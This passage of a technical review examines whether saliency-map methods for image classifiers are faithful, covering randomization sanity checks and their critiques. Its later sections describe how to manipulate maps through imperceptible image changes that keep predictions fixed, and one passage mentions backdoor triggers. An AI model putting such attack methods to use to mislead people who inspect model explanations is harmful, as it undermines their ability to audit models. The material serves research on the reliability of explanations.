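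Their experiments are consistent with the estimate and suggest that it is generous. A random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels returned a recognisable cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units returned noise. Even after they shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

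The deconvnet discards negative signals too, but it ignores which ReLUs were on. It therefore adds up the contributions of active and inactive filters, which cancel. In the three-layer network its map is noise, just like the gradient. With max-pooling, the deconvnet sends the signal back only to the position that won the pooling. The winner is usually a unit that was on, so the pooling record largely makes up for the missing ReLU record. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random network, the cat appeared in the deconvnet's map as well. Consistent with this, Springenberg and colleagues could get no sharp deconvnet pictures from the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. The pooling record is an imperfect substitute because some winners were off and some active units lost, which may explain the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

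The network's depth made little difference. When Nie and colleagues randomized all the weights in VGG-16, a classifier with 16 weight layers, both methods still redrew the photograph in fine detail.

### What training changes

The proof assumes random filters, so it does not cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters respond to only a small fraction of possible patches. A patch that activates no filter disappears from the map. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to disappear at that layer, and higher layers remove more. The resulting map is a partial copy of the image, typically the outlines of the object without its background, whereas an ordinary edge detector would also mark the edges in the background.

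Their explanation of why this copy is the same for every class is weaker. They found that the weights leading into two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer had nearly identical histograms, and inferred that all neurons in that layer send back nearly the same picture. But two unrelated lists of random numbers can also have identical histograms.

The experiments are more convincing. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the layers above random. The guided backpropagation map showed less of the background as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, training the fully connected layers hardly changed the map. Nie and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time in a fully trained network. Randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and randomizing one in the middle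 brought back the background, but randomizing one near the top did neither. This agrees with the corrected results of Adebayo and colleagues, in which only randomizing the lower layers distorted the map.

In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same, while the gradient map changed a great deal. That change is poor evidence that the gradient follows the class, because Smilkov and colleagues had seen gradients fluctuate between nearly identical images with the same prediction.

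Nie and colleagues describe the recovered image as "unrelated to the network decisions". This is fair if "decisions" means the choice between classes, but the map still depends partly on what the network learned, since the trained filters determine which patches appear.

### Layers that can only rescale the map

Some methods that don't apply a ReLU to the backward signal fail too, including versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A popular version, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions when it divides a neuron's score among its inputs. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron, they receive ¾, ¼ and none of its score. Sixt and colleagues showed why such a rule produces maps that depend little on the later layers.

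For a given image, each backward step under the z⁺ rule multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. The whole map is therefore

map = A₁A₂ ⋯ Aₙ v

where A₁ belongs to the layer nearest the image and v selects the class. Sixt and colleagues proved that such a product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The theorem assumes an endless sequence of matrices that settles down to a limit, and it excludes limits with a zero column or with two perpendicular columns.

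The powers of a small matrix illustrate the effect.

| Number of layers | Product | Cosine between the columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 0.8 |
| 2 | [[5, 4], [4, 5]] | 0.976 |
| 3 | [[14, 13], [13, 14]] | 0.997 |

If there are two classes, each column is the map for one of them. With one layer the maps are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which favour different pixels. With three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which would look the same on a heatmap. Each new column is a positive mixture of the old ones, so its direction lies between theirs, and the range of possible directions narrows with every layer. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the columns of [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] are perpendicular, and they stay perpendicular in every power of the matrix.

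Once the columns have lined up, the layers above can change only the overall magnitude of the map's values or, in some methods, their sign. Software rescales the values for display, so a change in magnitude is invisible.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the process gets in them. They replaced the scores at a late layer with two sets of random numbers, passed each set back through the same network, and computed the cosine between the two results at each earlier layer. In VGG-16 and in ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers, nearly all the modified methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the median cosine for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999.

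The methods that converged produced nearly the same map for the correct class as for a random class, with a structural similarity very close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this went unnoticed partly because the standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture. A map that highlights the only object present looks right whichever class it is meant to explain.

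Convergence in convolutional layers can also be local. One variant of LRP uses a rule equivalent to gradient times input in the fully connected layers and a positive-leaning rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomization mostly made its maps brighter in some regions and dimmer in others, while the details within each region stayed the same.

DeepLIFT does not converge like the other methods because it mixes positive and negative scores. In its rule for a linear layer, an input's positive score depends on positive scores that arrive through positive weights and negative scores that arrive through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that the mixing, rather than the use of a reference input, prevents convergence.

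The rank-one theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, because the method's matrices contain negative weights and the ReLU on the backward signal makes the procedure nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues found in their measurements that guided backpropagation also aligned random signals, but they rely on the analysis by Nie and colleagues for this case.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows more precisely where LRP loses sensitivity to the weights. It describes the backward pass as a probability distribution over routes from the output to the input, and compares these distributions as well as the maps. Randomizing the later layers changed the routes drastically from the first layer on. But after every layer of a vision transformer was randomized, the map from a common LRP rule had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original. The backward calculation responds to the weights, but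 much of that response disappears when it adds up the routes that end at each pixel.

### Is the map the information the network used?

Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule fail in similar ways, yet neither theory covers both. Zheng and colleagues offer one that does. They measure how closely a map R resembles the input x by the cosine between them, which they call alignment:

α(R, x) = ⟨R, x⟩ / (‖R‖ ‖x‖)

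They show that all these methods remove terms from the backward signal that would reduce its alignment with the activations of the layer below. In the two-unit network above, the gradient (0, −2) has an alignment of −0.45 with the input (2, 1), while the guided map (1, −1) has an alignment of 0.32.

They prove that for a random network with one hidden layer, any such rule returns approximately the input. The weights need not be Gaussian, but their distribution must favour no direction. A further theorem extends the argument to deeper networks. If the signal arriving at a layer resembles that layer's activations, the signal passed down resembles the layer's input more closely than it would if the arriving signal were random. The proof requires weight vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, which is nearly true of random weights and less true of trained ones. On VGG-16, alignment rose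 with the number of layers that used a modified rule, and it was higher with random weights than with trained ones.

Randomizing the top layers leaves this process intact, so the map hardly changes. Zheng and colleagues tested the explanation by removing weights instead. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the input neurons. Because the maps lost much of their content, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the methods are not inherently insensitive to the top layers. The result shows that the maps respond to some changes in those layers. But deleting nearly all of a layer's weights cuts most of the routes back to the image, which may change a map regardless of the weights' learned values.

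They use the theory to support a more favourable reading of the maps. They think a map shows the input information that the network used for its decision, rather than scoring the pixels. This would also explain why the methods do well when researchers cover the highlighted pixels and watch the prediction change.

The two-unit network is a counterexample to this reading. With the output h₁ − 5h₂, the network uses x₁ + x₂ far more than x₁ − x₂. The guided map shows only x₁ − x₂, even though it is better aligned with the input than the gradient is, as the theory predicts. Random networks are also a problem for this reading. Their maps reproduce the image more completely than those of trained networks and are the same for every class, so what appears in the map cannot be specific to any decision.

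Zheng and colleagues' own experiments also count against a strong version of the claim. They fed guided backpropagation maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as if the maps were images, and measured how much the evidence for its decision changed. A score of 1 means no change, and a score below 0 means a change larger than the original evidence. The scores formed one group above 0 and another below, with correct predictions more common in the upper group. For many images, then, the information supposedly in the map was not enough to reproduce the decision.

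Zheng and colleagues saw the same split with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network output a class chosen by an attacker. The maps highlighted the triggers for all four kinds of attack tested, but the map alone reproduced the decision for only two. Zheng and colleagues explain the low scores by saying that some information works only in context. That may be true, and a low score does not prove that the map is wrong, because the classifier never saw images like these maps in training. But the experiment cannot test the reading if high scores confirm it and low scores are attributed to missing context.

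A more modest reading is defensible, that a trained network's map shows roughly which parts of the image passed through the convolutional filters and so were available to the layers that determine the output. Zheng and colleagues use the map this way when they compare maps from different depths and find that VGG-16 loses colour in its lower layers and background in its higher ones. Such a comparison needs a random network as a control, because an untrained network's map would also reproduce much of the image. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this control to the related question of how well image patches can be reconstructed from a layer. It compares each trained layer with a random one on the same patches and finds that the effect of training differs between models.

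Even with a control, this reading cannot support claims about a particular class. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists this as a weakness of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, but medical researchers still use guided backpropagation for such claims. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses it to measure how relevant each part of a heart recording is to a chosen logit.

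## Were the randomization tests themselves sound?

The randomization tests rely on the assumption that a map must change with the weights if it is to explain what a network has learned. They also rely on the similarity score between maps reflecting that change and nothing else. Some users further assume that the best method is the one whose map changes most. Published critiques generally accept the first assumption but dispute the other two.

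### Black pixels and missing signs

The 2018 workshop paper reported rank correlations close to 1 between the integrated gradients maps of trained and randomized networks on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, attributed the high correlations to how the paper compared the maps. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. The workshop paper also took absolute values, which made zero the lowest possible score, so the black pixels tied for last place in both rankings.

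This inflates the correlation a great deal. Suppose that a share p of the pixels score zero in both maps, and that the other scores are positive and completely unrelated. In a large image, the rank correlation is then

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

which is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. Two networks with nothing in common would score almost as high as two identical ones. Sundararajan and Taly ran a simulation with random vectors, which also gave more than 0.8 when half the entries were shared zeros.

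They then repeated the cascading randomization on 50 MNIST images and compared the maps in different ways.

| What they compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Trained and randomized network, absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Trained and randomized network, absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Two random vectors, each multiplied by the same image, non-black pixels only | 0.424 |
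| Trained and randomized network, signs kept, all pixels | 0 |

Multiplying by the same image is enough to produce the 0.4 that remains on the non-black pixels. Keeping the signs removes both effects. The black pixels move to the middle of the ranking, and after randomization a bright pixel is as likely to land above them as below.

When Sundararajan and Taly displayed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as they randomized the network. The trained network's map covered whole strokes, while the random networks' maps were disjointed. The sum of the scores, which by completeness follows the network's output, also approached zero as the network became random. The usual display hides this drop because it stretches every map to full brightness.

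Sundararajan and Taly studied only integrated gradients on MNIST, and they did not argue that the method is trustworthy. The NeurIPS paper that followed added signed correlations but kept its warning about heatmaps of absolute values. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the facts. Sundararajan and Taly also accepted that how the heatmaps look matters, since people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

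In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested integrated gradients on photographs without the multiplication, which reduces the method to an average gradient. In an Inception network, the resulting maps looked random from the third stage of cascading randomization, while maps from the full method still showed the structure of the photograph. The SSIM score without the multiplication was little more than half that of the full method. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both versions, which is an easy way to see how much of a map comes from the image alone.

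### Does the task decide the result?

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight that digit. A random network's map may highlight it too, if the network represents its input reasonably well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps from trained and random networks on MNIST show nothing about the method. They suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

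They put the argument in the form of a causal graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that it influences the other. The graph contains the task T, the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random network, and the map S. The task influences both the images and the trained network, and the image and the network both influence the map. This leaves a "back-door path", M ← T → X → S, which connects the network to the map through their common cause. To close it, Yona and Greenfeld average over tasks:

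Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. A method is insensitive to the model only if Λ(x) is zero.

The task matters because it determines what the trained network has learned, but "confounding" is not quite the right word for this problem. The back-door path runs through the image, and each comparison blocks that path by using the same image for both networks. The criticism still holds in a simpler form, since a result on one task does not show how a method behaves on others.

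In their first experiment, Yona and Greenfeld deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged images from intact ones. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally likely, an intact digit comes from ordinary recognition with probability ⅔ and from the new task with probability ⅓. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the trained and random networks' maps was about zero on the ordinary task but clear on the new one, so Λ(x) is not zero and the method passes.

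In another experiment they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% test accuracy. Maps from guided backpropagation and from the plain gradient highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side. One came from a group of five classes and determined the label, and the other was a distractor. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. When one pair showed an espresso beside a distractor, both methods highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but highlighted both halves for a random network or a pretrained one without fine-tuning.

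These experiments improve on the original tests because the designers of the tasks knew which part of the image a correct map should highlight. They refute the claim that guided backpropagation is completely independent of the weights, which Adebayo and colleagues had already withdrawn, but not the narrower finding that it does not depend on the last layer. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with random ones and with networks trained on other tasks, and these can differ in every layer. A network trained to spot rectangles may have filters that barely respond to the strokes of a digit, and the theory of Nie and colleagues predicts that guided backpropagation would then leave the digit out. Testing the narrower finding requires networks with the same filters but different last layers, and Sixt and colleagues found that the maps for such networks were identical.

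The evidence is also limited to example maps from two methods, without similarity scores. A method passes the revised test if its map changes on any one of the tasks. This is a low bar, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that it may be too low to separate existing methods.

The kind of data and the architecture matter too. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts. Each token enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and they added up the scores over that list to get one score per token. After randomization, the typical cosine similarity between the new and original maps was close to zero, with or without the multiplication. They attribute this to positive and negative scores canceling in the sum, and to the lists having no visible structure like the outlines in a photograph. They also conclude that maps are more sensitive to the weights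 for text than for images, but this is less secure because they compare cosine similarity for text with SSIM for images. The typical rank correlation, which they computed for both, fell to nearly zero for text and images alike.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that success in these checks depends more on the model than on the saliency method. They scored maps for 15 detections by eye on six criteria, such as whether the texture changed after randomization. Guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on the detector SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and both of guided backpropagation scored 1.

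The EfficientDet result does not support guided backpropagation. As Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, that detector has no ReLUs for the method to modify, so guided backpropagation behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the method made a clear difference.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. In one, they replaced the 30 highest-scored patches of an image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how fast the class probability fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In randomization tests, the order was roughly reversed.

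The results are compatible, though Binder and colleagues found this extreme divergence surprising. Mahendran and Vedaldi had shown that backward passes pick out whatever object is prominent. In a photograph of one object, blurring that object lowers the probability of the correct class even if the map would have looked the same for any other class. Blurring patches therefore does not show whether a map responds to the last layer. Binder and colleagues themselves call the occlusion test imperfect because it uses implausible images and its results depend on how the images are altered.

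Their main objection to the randomization tests concerns the similarity scores. For a window of two maps A and B, SSIM contains the product

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a map's mean in the window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second fraction is close to zero. A method that returned new random noise for every network would therefore get an almost perfect score. In the supplement to their 2022 preprint, Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for a normalized squared error, so changing the measure does not solve the problem.

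Noise can make a method look more sensitive to the network's weights than it is. Suppose the informative part of a map has a correlation of 0.8 with its counterpart from the randomized network. A method that returns only this part scores 0.8. If another method adds independent noise that makes up three quarters of the variance in each map, it scores only 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, although the informative parts of the two methods' maps respond equally to randomization.

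Earlier work cited by Binder and colleagues found that gradients in deep ReLU networks, though not random, have statistics much like those of noise. This roughness may partly explain why gradient maps show low similarity after the weights are randomized. The gradient still passes the test, because the derivatives are real properties of the network and change when its weights do. But the roughness undermines the inference that the gradient explains a network better than a smoother method whose map changes less.

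Numerical error may have a similar effect on integrated gradients, because software approximates the integral with a finite sum. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which makes the sum less accurate. They measured infidelity, which is how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the input changes. Infidelity rose steeply after randomization and dropped again when they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function. A map may therefore change partly because the calculation has become less accurate.

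### What random top layers leave in place

At most stages of cascading randomization, the lower layers are still trained. Binder and colleagues argue that even a perfectly faithful map should then keep some of its structure. Suppose that a neuron with random weights receives a strong and a weak group of activations, none of them negative, and that every strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one. The weights are Gaussian with a mean of zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

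½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of weak activations / number of strong activations)

With a fivefold difference in strength, this is about 0.06 for groups of equal size and about 0.12 when there are four times as many weak activations as strong ones. The regions that were strongest before randomization will therefore usually still contribute most afterwards.

The theorem covers a single neuron. To see whether whole networks behave the same way, Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained VGG-16, randomized the rest five times, and computed LRP maps. The maps still highlighted the outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick, but did not highlight a lake or a lawn. Part of this follows logically. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so a faithful map has to score that pixel near zero both before and after randomization.

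This is a good reason not to expect similarity to fall to zero while some layers are still trained, but it does not account for guided backpropagation's failure. When the last layer changes, a faithful map may still highlight the same regions, but at least some of its scores or their signs should change, and guided backpropagation's do not. Its map also still resembles the image after every layer has been randomized, when no trained features remain to explain the resemblance.

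Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged, are another reason for maps to stay similar. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, a network with such connections, and found that the 1,000 logits were still significantly correlated with their original values. They approximate the randomized network as a sum:

f(x; θ) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

Only A depends on the random weights θ; B passes through the skip connection. If most of the output comes from B, a faithful map should barely change. In one example, the part of the LRP map from the skip connection stayed practically the same. The part from the random layer changed a lot, but it was too weak to alter the overall map.

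This objection is convincing when researchers randomize one layer inside such a network. It does not apply to the final layer, where cascading randomization begins, because no connection skips that layer. Inception v3, the network in most of the original ImageNet tests, has no skip connections of this kind.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score "should only be used as a binary test" for whether randomization affects the map. The score can reveal that a method ignores certain weights, but not that a method with a similarity of 0.1 is better than one with 0.3. They do not dispute that explanations should depend on the model's parameters, but they question the test's practical purpose, since nobody deploys a network with random top layers. That objection is weaker, because the random network is a control that shows what a map looks like when little or nothing the network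 learned is left to explain.

They also suggest improvements, such as comparing only the pixels the model responds to, or leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Each must be adapted to the architecture, so the test would no longer work the same way for every network.

### Attempts to repair the measurement

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two new versions of the weight test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024) and reported detailed results in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). To deal with noise, the "smooth" version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the networks. It also randomizes from the bottom layer up, so that trained features do not persist below the random layers.

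Averaging greatly raised the similarity scores of gradient methods but hardly changed those of guided backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also changes the method under test, since a gradient map averaged over noisy copies of the input is a SmoothGrad map. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing noise inherent to a method may bias its evaluation.

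The "efficient" version does away with similarity scores. It sorts the values of a map into bins and computes their entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map e to the fully random network's map ê:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

For example, if 90% of the values in e fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the values in ê fall equally in the two bins, its entropy is 0.69 and q is about 1.1. The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so its explanation should be too.

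This version avoids the bias of SSIM but no longer compares the maps pixel by pixel, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each score, not on where they are. If the trained network's map highlighted a dog and the random network's map highlighted an equal area of sky, q could be zero. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the measure ignores location. Purely random maps scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP.

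Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are by checking whether results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under severe ones. In each of 16 settings, at least one of the new versions scored higher than the original. The margin ranged from 0.001 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some differences were not statistically significant. A test that is reliable in this sense may still not measure faithfulness.

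Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree and so passed the binary test. Sixt and colleagues found no change when they randomized the last layer, but Hedström and colleagues worked upwards from the bottom layer or randomized every layer. The two results are therefore compatible, and a pass or a failure applies only to the layers that were randomized.

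### How researchers use the test now

The weight test has become standard despite these objections. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a fidelity metric suitable for any type of explanation that has a similarity measure.

Some recent studies use the randomization test as a binary check of whether a map depends on the model's weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces saliency masks that can look like the output of an edge detector. To test whether they depend only on the image, the study randomized all the classifier's weights and computed new masks for 100 ImageNet images. The new masks had a correlation of 0.278 with the originals, and the selected regions overlapped by only about 4%, so the masks do depend on the weights. Without a comparison between two random networks, it is unclear how much of the remaining correlation comes from the image.

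*GNN-VIEW* (2026) includes that comparison. It applies integrated gradients to a model of the earth system and randomizes the model with five different seeds. It then compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps, the random models' maps with each other, and all the maps with the input. Comparing the random models' maps with each other shows how similar two maps of the same input can be without any training, which the noise masks of Adebayo and colleagues could not show. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both did fairly well, so the poor result on images did not carry over to this model.

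Other studies use the amount of change as a quality score. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers, computes a score of one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, and compares these scores across models of different sizes. Noise affects this kind of score as Binder and colleagues described. Ten layers are also a much larger share of a small network than of a large one, so the scores are hard to compare across sizes.

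*LAYER* (2025), a medical imaging study of low back pain, counts a significant drop in the average size of the saliency scores as proof that they depend on learned weights. The drop doesn't prove this, because a random network can produce the same pattern with smaller scores. In the methods that Sixt and colleagues analysed, the later layers can do little except rescale the map, so a method that fails the original test could pass this one.

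*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compares saliency methods by faithfulness, localization and robustness instead. It splits a trained ReLU network into two parts with only non-negative weights and computes saliency maps from them. One of its methods, SplitLRP, passes scores back through these weights. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues about products of non-negative matrices therefore suggests that SplitLRP's maps depend little on the later layers.

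Zimmermann and Loho's measures give conflicting results about how good these maps are. On VGG-16, the highest SplitLRP score was on the correct object in 87% of the images. But when they replaced the 5% of pixels with the highest scores, the class logit fell less than it did for a random map (0.151 against 0.203 on their measure).

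## How can a tiny change to the image change the map but not the prediction?

The randomization tests change the network and keep the image the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) instead kept a trained network fixed and searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its saliency map but not its predicted class. An imperceptible change can also flip the prediction, as it did when the network labeled the panda a busby, but an attack on the map is harder to notice because the prediction stays the same.

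Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. No colour value could change by more than a limit ε, which was 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale in the examples here. Each attack took 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map fastest. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third moved the scores into a chosen region. They kept the most altered map for which the predicted class had not changed.

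For comparison, they also moved every colour value up or down by ε at random. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods, but the overall shape of the map mostly stayed the same. The deliberate attacks lowered both the overlap and the rank correlation much further and moved the highlighted region. In one photograph, which the network labelled "trailer truck" before and after the attack, the highlight moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

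They found a similar contrast for influence functions, which score training images instead of pixels. Random changes to the image lowered the rank correlation between the old and new scores to about 0.8, while deliberate changes of similar size lowered it to nearly zero.

### How a steady output can hide a turning gradient

To explain these results, Ghorbani and colleagues used the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the logit S. If δ is the change to the image, then

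S(x + δ) − S(x) ≈ ∇S · δ, and ∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

An attacker needs a small change δ that barely affects the logit but changes the map a lot. Keeping the logit constant rules out only one of the 150,528 independent directions in which a 224 × 224 colour image can change.

A function of two variables shows the effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 0.002 cos(1000x₂)

The function f(x) = x₁ − 0.002 cos(1000x₂) is a plain slope in x₁ with a fine ripple in x₂. Its gradient is (1, 2 sin(1000x₂)). At the point (1, 0), f is 0.998 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map gives x₂ a score of zero. Raising x₂ by 0.001 brings f to 0.999, but the gradient is now (1, 1.68), and x₂ has the higher score. Lowering x₁ by 0.0009 at the same time would cancel the rise in f without changing the new gradient. The only nonzero entry of the Hessian H at (1, 0) is 2,000, so for the step δ = (0, 0.001), Hδ = (0, 2), which is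 fairly close to the true gradient change of (0, 1.68).

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that images are vulnerable because they have so many pixels. In a model with a single unit, S = g(w · x), every entry of the gradient changes by the same proportion:

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

If δ moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For d equal weights and a w of length 1, that sum is √d, which is 388 for an ImageNet picture and 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. This is consistent with the finding that CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack.

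If every entry of the gradient changes by the same proportion, the gradient gets longer or shorter but still points along w. Ghorbani and colleagues normalize their maps, so the map of a single-unit model would not change at all, and this model cannot fully explain their results. Changing the gradient's direction takes at least two units with different weights. Ghorbani and colleagues also analyse a two-layer network, and show that the image change that most disturbs the map can point in a different direction from the one that most disturbs the prediction. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, these two directions were typically close to perpendicular. Two random directions in so many dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, but near-perpendicularity is enough for an attacker to change the map with little effect on the prediction.

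The Hessian also needs care in a ReLU network, whose output consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. Within a piece the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero, and at a kink the gradient jumps. Attackers therefore search on a copy of the network that has a smooth function, the softplus, in place of each ReLU:

softplus(t) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βt))

A large β gives almost the same function as the ReLU, and a small β rounds off its corner. Attackers then test the altered image on the original network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, says the attacks can change a map by an arbitrarily large amount. That cannot be true of a fixed ReLU network, because it has a finite number of linear pieces and so a finite number of gradients.

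### Choosing the map in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also decide what the new map will look like. If h is the map, g the network's output and hᵗ the target, they changed the image to minimise

‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

The first term makes the map more like the target, and the second keeps all the class scores close to their original values. In one example the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a photograph of a dog was altered so that its map resembled the map for a cat. The experiments covered 100 ImageNet images for each of six methods on VGG-16, including the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted class stayed the same, and the median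 change in the output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other architectures.

Their explanation is geometric. All the images with the same output as x form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour lines. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. For a network with softplus activations, they proved that

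‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface near p, d is the distance between the two images along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the weights.

In the ripple example, λ is 2,000 and the path between the two points with equal output is about 0.0014 long, so the bound is 2.8. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound rules nothing out. The actual change is 0.99. An upper bound cannot prove that curvature is what makes an attack succeed, but it is useful for identifying β as something a defender can lower, and the experiments with smoothing support that.

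Recent attacks require less access or target other kinds of map. *eXIAA* (2025) describes a one-step attack that needs neither the network's weights nor its architecture and uses the explanation of an image from the runner-up class. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It targets maps of how closely each patch of an image matches a phrase. The attack changed class probabilities by at most 0.004. On ImageNet, the overlap between the patches highlighted before and after the attack (their intersection divided by their union) was 0.45 to 0.55. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so those maps mostly stayed the same.

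### Is the map fragile, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues think the maps differ because the network itself is fragile, and they did not conclude that saliency methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, use the same point to criticise the attacks as tests of a method. Two inputs that look alike to a person may set off different computations in a network, and a faithful map should then differ too. The same label is weak evidence of the same computation, since with two classes even random reasoning would produce it half the time. This objection has less force against Dombrowski and colleagues, who held all the class scores nearly constant, but even identical scores can come from different activations inside the network. The attack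 on CLIP is a clear case, because it works by changing the internal representations of the patches from which the map is computed.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) calls it "clearly undesirable" for an explanation to be much more sensitive than the model. If an explanation varies much more than the model does around an image, its infidelity (its error in predicting changes in the output) cannot be small everywhere near that image.

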